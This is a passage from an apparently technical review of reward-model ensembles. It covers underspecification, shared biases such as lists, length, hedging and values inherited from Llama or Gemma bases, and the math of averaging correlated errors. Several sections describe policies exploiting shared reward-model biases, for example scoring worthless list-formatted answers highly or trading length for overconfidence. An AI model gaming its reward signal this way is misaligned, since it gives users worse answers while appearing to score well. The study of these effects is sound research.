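Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerates the unwanted feature. This cut the preference for vague answers by 30 points and for jargon by 26, and agreement with raters improved on both. The preference for long answers fell by 15 points, but disagreement with raters changed by only −3.4 points (95% interval −17.8 to 11.0), so agreement may not have improved. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose slightly, also within the margin of error.

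Removing one shared bias can also push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against the Skywork Llama 8B reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had moved from its starting level.

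Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Part of the drop in accuracy could instead come from brevity itself, because a policy pushed to write short answers has less room to work them out. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, with four seeds per setting. Still, the direction of the result fits the table above. All five of Fein and colleagues' models score hedged answers lower, so correcting every member of an ensemble for length would leave the policy another shared bias to exploit. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough measurements of other biases in the optimised policy's outputs to rule this out.

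### Biases that any base model could pick up

Some of these biases can be traced to the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer used a structured format, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. TL;DR's labels tend to favor length and copying. A reward model can learn these patterns whichever base model it starts from, and the calculation for lists suggests that a preference of a few percentage points in the labels can be enough for it to do so.

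The penalty on padded answers probably comes from the data too. Skywork and AllenAI each used curated data to train reward models on Llama and Qwen bases, and all four models overcorrected in the same way.

The models Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison between the influence of the base and that of the training recipe. The Skywork and AllenAI Llama models start from the same Llama 3.1 8B family but learned from different data. The Skywork Llama and Qwen 8B models share a recipe but not a base. The two Skywork models agree with a user's wrong answer 31% and 24% of the time, and the AllenAI model 58%. Padding lowers the two Skywork models' performance by 7.5 and 13.9 points, and the AllenAI model's by 25.0. On both tests, the Skywork Llama model is closer to the Qwen model with the same recipe than to the AllenAI model with the same base. The comparison covers only three models,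 with no repeated training runs to show how much such figures vary by chance.

The source of the hedging penalty is less clear. It appears in models with different recipes and different bases, so it could come from the labels, if raters everywhere tend to reward a confident tone. It could also come from pretraining, if the web pages that all these base models learned from contain mostly confident statements. Neither study tested which explanation is correct.

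## Why do preference data leave shared mistakes in place?

Training on preference data corrects only the mistakes that make a reward model worse at predicting raters' choices. If giving lists a high score doesn't worsen predictions on the training pairs, reward models with and without that tendency fit the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues found this underspecification in their T5 reward models. It explains how one reward model can go wrong, but not why a whole ensemble goes wrong in the same way, since we would expect members to differ where the data don't determine the scores.

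### Choices that the data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the architecture, data, optimiser and settings) underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors can behave very differently on other data.

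D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A disease that spreads fast and clears quickly fits the counts as well as one that spreads slowly and lasts longer, yet the predicted peaks can be orders of magnitude apart. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

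If they had started every run from the same D, every run would have given the same forecast, with no sign that the data did not support it. Ensemble members can likewise agree where the data leave a choice open, as long as they share something else that settles it. Three things could do this for reward models:

- **The base model's features.** If the base model represents list format prominently, every reward model built on it can easily use list format to predict choices.
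- **A lean in the preference data.** If raters choose lists slightly more often than they should, every reward model trained on their choices learns to favour lists.
- **The architecture and training method.** Gradient descent from small starting weights does not pick at random among the solutions that fit.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by bias in the training data, which they call structural, from failures caused by underspecification. Their example of a structural failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any accurate classifier would have used it. Structural failures should appear in every identically trained model, whereas failures from underspecification should vary with the random seed, so D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification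 by retraining with new seeds. Variation shows that the data allowed more than one solution, but agreement doesn't show that they allowed only one. D'Amour and colleagues themselves call the test conservative.

### A two-feature example

Suppose each response has two features, its quality a and the extent b to which it uses list format. Its true value is 2a, and a reward model scores it as w_a·a + w_b·b. In every training pair, the better response is higher by 1 in both a and b, so the two scores differ by w_a + w_b. If raters choose the better response 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when w_a + w_b = 2, since σ(2) is about 0.88. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all satisfy this, and they have the same loss on held-out pairs of the same kind.

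The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. The two features always rise together, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A member that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 1, which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Now suppose a policy writes a worthless response in heavy list format, with a = 0 and b = 5. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 5. A good answer in plain prose, with a = 2 and b = 0, has a true value of 4 but scores only 2.

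Changing the seed barely helps. If the starting weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.07 for the final w_b and 0.35 for the worthless list's score. The members would all score the list at about 5, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for confidence. The starting weights would need a standard deviation of about 2 before one member in four gave list format a negative weight. The data determine the sum of each member's weights but not how much the members differ.

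Starting weights can matter more in practice, which may be part of why Banerjee and colleagues' ten scalar heads disagreed.

### Different base models disagree and still make the mistake

Suppose the members have different base models, and each base represents list format at its own scale s, so the reward model receives s·b instead of b. Training now requires v_a + s·v_b = 2, where v_a and v_b are the weights on the features as the base represents them. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches v_a = 2/(1 + s²) and v_b = 2s/(1 + s²). The worthless list then scores 10s²/(1 + s²).

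| Scale s | Effective weight on quality | Effective weight on list format | Worthless list (true value 0) | Good plain answer (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

These three members disagree visibly, and the one with s = 0.5 ranks the two answers correctly. But an ensemble of all three still ranks the worthless list higher. The list wins by 5 to 2 under the mean and the median, by 2 to 0.8 under the minimum, and by 2.55 to 1.02 under the mean minus one standard deviation. It also wins under the mean minus two standard deviations, by 0.10 to 0.04.

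The scale changes how much credit lists get, but the sign of that credit comes from the training pairs, in which lists always accompany quality. With small starting weights, a member gives lists no credit only if s = 0, meaning its base does not represent list format at all, which is very unlikely for a language model trained on a large part of the web. Different base models therefore need not produce the opposing biases that make the minimum and the disagreement penalty effective.

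Biased labels have a different effect from a gap in the data. Suppose we add pairs in which the responses are equally good but only one is a list, and raters choose the list 53% of the time. Training now fixes w_b separately, at about 0.12, for any starting weights and any positive scale. Every member gives the worthless list 0.6, and changing the seed or base model does not alter this. The error is much smaller than 5, though, because the new pairs separate format from quality. In this example, the gap in the data causes a larger error than the slight bias in the labels.

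D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a case in which an ensemble would work well, using networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer, in the limit of very large size. For any one such network, they can construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but barely affects a network with a different random first layer. A policy that exploited one member would therefore not exploit the others. But if two members have the same first layer and the same data, and their second layers both start at zero, they end up with identical weights, and any shift that breaks one also breaks the other. A finetune ensemble is somewhere between these two cases, since its members start with the same features but can change them.

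### Training the whole network

The two-feature example trains only the final weights, as if the base model were frozen, but fine-tuning usually updates every layer in a reward model. To see how this changes the result, suppose the example has two trainable layers. The first turns a and b into the base's features and starts at the scales above. The second combines those features into a score and starts at zero.

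List format and quality always rise together in the training pairs, so each update to the first layer changes its response to both by the same amount, and the network gradually treats them as one feature. With small training steps, the three scores for the worthless list end at about 3.2, 5 and 7.7 instead of 2, 5 and 8. Full fine-tuning here brings the members' scores slightly closer together and raises the minimum. This result depends on the model being linear, and a real network could behave differently.

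Evidence from image networks suggests that fine-tuning changes some layers much more than others. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports that fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones even when the new images look unlike the old. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared the internal features of networks trained to diagnose chest X-rays, using a similarity score that is 1 for equivalent features. Two networks fine-tuned from one ImageNet checkpoint scored 0.82 in the first block of layers and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from random weights never scored above 0.05. The shared checkpoint thus gave the networks very similar early features, but their late features, from which the final layer computes its answer, had largely diverged.

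### One hundred copies of BERT

The two-feature example predicts that members with the same base and data end up nearly identical. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this directly in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Like the members of a finetune ensemble, the copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples.

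McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows accuracy across the 100 copies on five of the types of pair where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Guessing gets 50% right.

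| Type of pair | Example of the first sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Misleading object | The managers heard the secretary resigned | 0% | 2% | 5% |
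| Either-or sentence | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The results for swapped subjects and for prepositional phrases contradict the prediction. With the same base and the same data, some copies mostly avoided the shortcut while others used it every time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches. This can't happen in the linear example, where a small difference at the start stays small.

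But all 100 copies failed almost completely on passives and the last two types. The fine-tuning seed therefore changed some generalisations greatly and left others unchanged, and accuracy on held-out examples did not show which ones differed between seeds.

Disagreement is also not enough for an ensemble to succeed. Suppose all 100 copies voted on the swapped pairs. The majority is right only when at least half the copies are right, so with a mean accuracy of 19%, it can be right on at most 38% of the pairs. The ensemble would get at least 62% wrong, even though the best copy got 66% right.

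The copies also made many of the same mistakes on familiar data. All 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out examples, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. Since each was wrong on about 16% of examples, at least 78% of one copy's mistakes must also have been mistakes for the other. McCoy and colleagues found that some of the labels look wrong, so some of these may not be the models' mistakes.

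### Repeating the pretraining

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 BERT models with different starting weights and orders of training text, and fine-tuned each five times per task. They then measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

| Test | Same base | Different bases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, familiar examples | 93.6% | 90.1% |
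| HANS, pairs where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 97.1% | 95.6% |

Pairs of models with different bases disagreed about 55% more often than pairs with the same base, both on familiar examples (9.9% versus 6.4%) and on the unfamiliar HANS examples (18.1% versus 11.7%). Sellam and colleagues stress that the gap widens on HANS, from 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points, but it does not widen in relative terms. The T5 reward models behaved similarly, with the gap already present among just two responses.

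The 81.9% agreement on HANS is not reassuring either, because models with different bases are probably agreeing on wrong answers most of the time. McCoy and colleagues' copies got only about 15% of these pairs right on average.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each one 20 times. On the sentence-inference task, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their accuracy on harder tests varied far more, depending on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. A rough estimate from the reported F statistics is that the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance in accuracy on HANS and about 55% on a test with spelling errors, and the fine-tuning seed accounts for the rest. These percentages could be well off because there were only five pretraining runs.

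Stereotypes about gender and occupation are closer to a shared mistake that the data do not rule out. D'Amour and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's tendency to link a profession with women and the share of women in that profession. The correlation was well above zero in all 100 models, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 on a sentence-similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. It was only weakly related to accuracy (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a model could do well on either task without relying heavily on gender.

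Sellam and colleagues found the same pattern with 25 pretraining runs. On a similar pronoun test, the correlation averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between bases. Random variation in fine-tuning alone would have produced about 0.05. The choice of base therefore affected the strength of the stereotype, but zero is still four standard deviations below the mean. As in the example with different scales, changing the base changes the size of the error but not its sign. All these models pretrained on Wikipedia and books and learned each task from the same data, so either the pretraining text or the task data could have caused the shared direction.

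### Do networks from one checkpoint make the same mistakes?

Neyshabur and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay partway between those of two trained networks. When the two had been fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, the intermediate networks performed as well as they did, and sometimes slightly better. The two fine-tuned networks therefore lay in one basin, a connected region of weight settings with low loss. When the two had been trained from random weights, the intermediate networks performed much worse, even if both had started from the same random weights.

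Neyshabur and colleagues state that fine-tuned networks, which lie in the same basin, make similar mistakes, but their counts support this only in part. On a set of clip-art images, two fine-tuned networks shared about 84% of their mistakes and two networks trained from random weights shared about 87%. The randomly initialized pair was much less accurate (58% against 74%), and less accurate networks share more mistakes by chance. Correcting for this, using a test-set size implied by the reported accuracies, gives an error correlation of about 0.78 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the randomly initialized pair.

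On the X-rays, where accuracy was similar, the fine-tuned pair shared more of its mistakes than the networks trained from random weights on all five diseases, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. The networks trained from random weights had no pretrained base in common, yet they shared between 64% and 95% of their mistakes. Most of the overlap here must come from the architecture, the training data and the difficulty of the images, which both kinds of pair had in common.

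Language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also end up in different basins. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues (2022) of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies, which all started from the same BERT weights. The copies that used grammar on the HANS pairs lay in separate basins from those that relied on word overlap. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning can reach several different solutions.

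There is also evidence that the starting point matters more than the path fine-tuning takes from it. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) transferred the weight changes from fine-tuning an image network pretrained on 10% of ImageNet to one pretrained on all of it. The resulting network generalised as well as its better starting point allowed, even though the changes came from the weaker network. This test measured overall generalisation, and two networks can generalise equally well while making different mistakes.

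### Fine-tuning as a source of variety

The BERT copies and the image networks are not reward models, and nobody optimised a policy against them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models from the same base model. Each member had a new random final layer and was fine-tuned in full on a different random half of the comparisons. The members' disagreement was still only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving conjectured that a reward model must stay close to its base to benefit from pretraining, which keeps the members of an ensemble from differing much.

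The trade-off may be weaker in some models than in others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test error across runs was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Without the noise from using a finite test set, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08, so the seed had a substantial effect on the larger model and almost none on the smaller. Larger T5 reward models also depended more on the fine-tuning seed than smaller ones.

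That kind of variety may not help an ensemble. The paper treats the larger model's spread as a case of unstable fine-tuning, so some of its runs may have been bad. A member that scores responses badly, like the old DeBERTa reward model, adds disagreement without correcting the others' errors.

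## What do reward models inherit from their base model?

Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint keep very similar early features. Because a base model trains on far more text than any preference dataset contains, associations from that text could also survive fine-tuning and affect the reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) gives the most direct evidence of this. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tend to rank words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Google's Gemma tend to favor words about relationships. This kind of gap appeared even when both learned from the same preference data.

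### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, few enough to try them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete answer. This ranks all one-token answers from best to worst and, unlike sampling, can't miss a high-scoring one.

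All ten models did well on RewardBench. The table shows the first three distinct words in each ranking, counting only tokens found in both vocabularies and ignoring capitalization.

| Base | Reward model | Top three words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | QRM, 27B | love, joy, potential |
| | Skywork, 27B | love, life, joy |
| | Skywork v0.2, 27B | love, joy, happiness |
| | GRM, 2B | love, wonder, bliss |
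| Llama 3 | QRM, 8B | love, life, happiness |
| | Skywork v0.2, 8B | life, love, disputed |
| | URM, 8B | love, life, happiness |
| | GRM, 8B | love, subjective, life |
| | GRM, 3B | freedom, love, life |
| | ArmoRM, 8B | love, happiness, life |

The 2026 paper opens by comparing two of these models, the 2B and 3B GRMs, which the same developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked "love" first and the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, the sharpest contrast in the table. "Love" ranks first for eight of the ten models and second for the other two, so the base model changes the order of the answers more than it changes which answers rank highly.

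### How much the base model explains

Christian and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of models with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In their 2026 paper, whether two models had the same base predicted τ with R² = 0.27, meaning that the choice of base accounts for about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences between models.

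This figure is for the base model alone. The 2025 analysis also included the developer, the number of parameters, and two models' closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard. With all four factors in one regression, leaderboard closeness accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The best-fitting regression kept leaderboard closeness (coefficient 0.69) and the base model (0.05).

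These factors are hard to separate with ten models. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models have 8 billion or fewer and ranked between 10th and 20th. The 27% is therefore decent evidence that the base matters, but a poor estimate of the size of its effect.

### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues described the differences using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They scored these words with the same ten reward models on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

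On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. This reversal suggests that the models weren't simply giving high scores to words like "success" regardless of the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the spread is roughly normal, a d of 0.4 means that communion words would rank higher in a randomly chosen Gemma ranking than in a randomly chosen Llama ranking about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

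Results were less clear for a second word list, which covered five moral foundations. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values.

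### Tracing the leaning to the language model

If the leaning comes from the base model, it should be present before any preference training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the raw pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

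They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, as in the earlier example with lists, a reward r multiplies a response's starting probability by e^(r/β). The same rule works backwards. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)],

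where c(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x and so does not affect their order. This is called an implicit reward.

As an invented example, suppose π₁ answers "freedom" 1% of the time and π₂ answers it 30% of the time, with all other answers keeping their relative proportions. With β = 0.05, as in the T5 Helpfulness runs, the implicit reward for "freedom" is only 0.19 higher than for the other answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to 55% of raters choosing "freedom" over any one of the others. So a large shift in how often a language model gives an answer can correspond to a small difference in reward.

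The raw formula has a practical flaw. If a junk token has a probability of one in a trillion under π₁ and one in a million under π₂, its log-ratio is 13.8, much higher than the 3.4 for "freedom", although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities under π₁ and π₂. "Freedom" now scores 0.53, and the junk token scores 0.000007. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words of authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". With the prompt format used in that training, the weighted score put all ten at the top of the list of differences between the copy and the original.

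They then applied the weighted score to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Among more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

These comparisons involve only language models, so they don't show how the leaning gets into a reward model. A standard reward model has a new scalar head, so whatever it inherits must come through the hidden states underneath. Christian and colleagues leave open exactly how this happens. As in the two-feature example in the previous section, the base may represent some features at a larger scale than others, and the reward model may then rely more on those.

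### Same data, different base

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings, saving a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's preference collection, the two models' agency and communion rankings differed most at the start. The gap narrowed over the first four saved copies and then stabilised about a third of the way through training, without closing.

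The words whose rankings changed most show the two models converging. The Gemma model's ranking of "choice" rose, and its rankings of "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. The Llama model's rankings of "families" and "marriages" rose, and its ranking of "accuracy" fell.

More data further narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models. When the training was repeated with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, the source of the data made little difference, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close the gap.

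That threshold may not carry over to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma model. Its gap with the Llama model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs.

The gap was also still large in two Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs), one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that had been trained on more than 630,000 pairs. GRMs keep the base model's language head and add a regulariser, a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text. The regulariser could well preserve the base model's leanings too, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The 2B and 3B models with the "love" and "freedom" rankings are also GRMs, so the regulariser may have increased the contrast between them.

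The threshold of 100,000 pairs also comes from very few runs. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so their results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the leaning, or erase it sooner.

### Other traits that may be inherited

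The Gemma 2B GRM ranked "sonder" among its best answers to the "greatest thing" prompt, which looks more like a mistake than a preference. John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, and few people would call it the greatest thing ever. "Sonder" was also among the top tokens of the reward model that Christian and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, both early in training and at the end. Both models learned partly from Skywork's data, so they may share more than their base. Llama can't be compared on this word because "sonder" is not a single token in its vocabulary.

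Reward models may also inherit formatting preferences. In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the token furthest towards Gemma was the marker for bold text, ahead of "Love". In 2025, Christian and colleagues had searched for the two- and three-token answers that the Gemma 2B GRM scored highest, and the top answers for "greatest thing" were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with bold markers attached. Raters may like bold text as well, so this one match does not show whether the reward model's preference for it came from the base model or from the raters.

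The 2025 study also found that the reward models tended to score common English words higher. This held in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference carries over from the base model, since language models give common words high probability. Common words are also more positive on average, and the effect was less consistent after controlling for this. It remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

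Some shared departures from human judgement probably do not come from the base model. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers have ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The models' rankings agreed more with each other (average τ of 0.55) than with the volunteers' (0.29). The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect the cause is harmlessness training, in which rejected responses often mention identity groups. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

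### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the controlled experiment with reward models. Two studies of language models had results consistent with it, and one of them varied the random seed.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the twelve resulting models, such as answering differently when the same facts are framed differently. The models' bias scores grouped more tightly by base model than by dataset. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter groups, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random grouping.

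The ordering is clear, but 0.104 is low, so the two groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and Itzhak and colleagues chose them partly because some of their biases went in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which makes the result more convincing.

The seed mattered less than the base model, but its effect was not negligible. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. Averaging over seeds gave a more stable pattern, which correlated with the biases of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

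In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how policies balance honesty against kindness, for example when someone asks about a bad cake. They trained Qwen and Llama policies on two preference datasets with two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the differences between Qwen and Llama mostly persisted across datasets. A policy's own leanings can therefore affect the optimisation, separately from those of the reward models that score it.

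### The limits of one-word answers

Reward models learn from whole replies, so a single-word reply is far from anything in their training data. The 54 prompts are also variations on two questions, differing in phrases such as "ever" or "of all time", so they show that the result survives rewording but not that it would appear in a reply about, say, a career decision. Christian and colleagues cite the 2025 searches over several tokens as evidence that the result extends to longer answers, but those searches used only one reward model, the Gemma 2B GRM, so they cannot show a difference between base families.

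Prompt format can change results greatly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on questions about utilitarian ethics. They scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with one template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with an instruction that matched the task. On a test of stereotypes, changing the template reversed the sign of one model's result.

### What this means for an ensemble

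Reward models that share a base should share these leanings. The experiment did not measure this directly, since it trained only one reward model per base and setting, but the six public Llama models come from five developers and still leaned towards agency as a group. Averaging such models would keep the leaning, and even a slight leaning could noticeably change a policy, as with lists.

However, the study varied the base family, not the pretraining seed. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, vocabulary, training text and instruction tuning, any of which could have caused their different leanings. If the cause is the training text, the members of a pretrain ensemble like the T5 one would probably all lean the same way. Whether combining Llama and Gemma members would cancel their leanings depends on how independent their errors are in general.

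A leaning is also not necessarily an error, since the question of the greatest thing ever has no correct answer. The gap between Llama and Gemma therefore shows that at least one family differs from raters' average answer, but not which one or by how much. Measuring errors would require human rankings of the same words, as in the EloEverything comparison, or replies of known quality.

Collecting more preference data should help, since some reward models, including the T5 Helpfulness ones, were trained on far fewer than the 100,000 pairs it took to close the gap here. But more data also makes the ensemble members converge on any bias in the labels.

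## How much can averaging help when errors are correlated?

The gain from averaging depends on ρ, the average correlation between two ensemble members' errors across responses. When ρ is positive, some error remains no matter how many members are added.

### The variance of an averaged error

Put all the scores on one scale, and let a member's error be its score minus the response's true quality. Suppose there are J members, whose errors average zero across responses and all have variance σ². The variance of their sum is the J individual variances plus the covariances of all J(J − 1) ordered pairs of members, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum by J to get the mean error divides the variance by J²:

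Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, 1/J goes to zero and (J − 1)/J goes to one, so the variance approaches ρσ². If ρ is positive and stays fixed, adding members cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

The formula can also be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The first term is the shared error, and the second is the member-specific error, which is the only term that depends on J.

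The effective number of members expresses the result as a head count. It is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same variance:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Afrin and Shihab trace this quantity to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. For an ensemble of five, the formulas give these values, with variance as a fraction of a single member's variance.

| ρ | Variance, five members | Effective number | Variance, unlimited members | Highest possible effective number |
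|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Five members achieve 80% of the variance reduction that an unlimited number would, whatever the value of ρ. At ρ = 0.5, going from five members to an unlimited number lowers the variance from 0.60 to 0.50. Keeping five members and lowering ρ to 0.375 also gives a variance of 0.50.

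Negative correlations would help even more. With five members, ρ can go as low as −0.25, where the errors cancel completely. Members trained on the same preferences are unlikely to reach that value.

### Adding members of a different kind

The limit applies when each new member is as correlated with the existing members as they are with one another. Hossain and colleagues derive a similar limit for language model judges and caution that it does not apply to every pattern of correlations. Adding members of a different kind lowers the average ρ.

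Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors correlate at 0.8 between members with the same base model and at 0.4 between members with different ones.

| Ensemble | Average ρ | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five members, one base | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited members, one base | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two members, two bases | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Ten members, five from each of two bases | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Five members, five bases | 0.40 | 0.52 |

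Two members with different bases beat any number with the same base. Five members with five bases also beat ten members with two.

However, the new members must be about as accurate as the old ones. If one member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and another's has 3, their plain average has an error variance of 2.5 even when the errors are independent, compared with 1 for the first member alone.

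### What selection does to the remaining error

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but the response that best-of-n selects has usually been scored too high. In an August 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab use the variance formula to bound this overestimate.

Their model, described in the first section, splits a candidate's mean error into an offset for the prompt and a part z that depends on the response. The winner's overstatement is the offset plus the winner's z. That z cannot exceed the largest z among the n candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest z.

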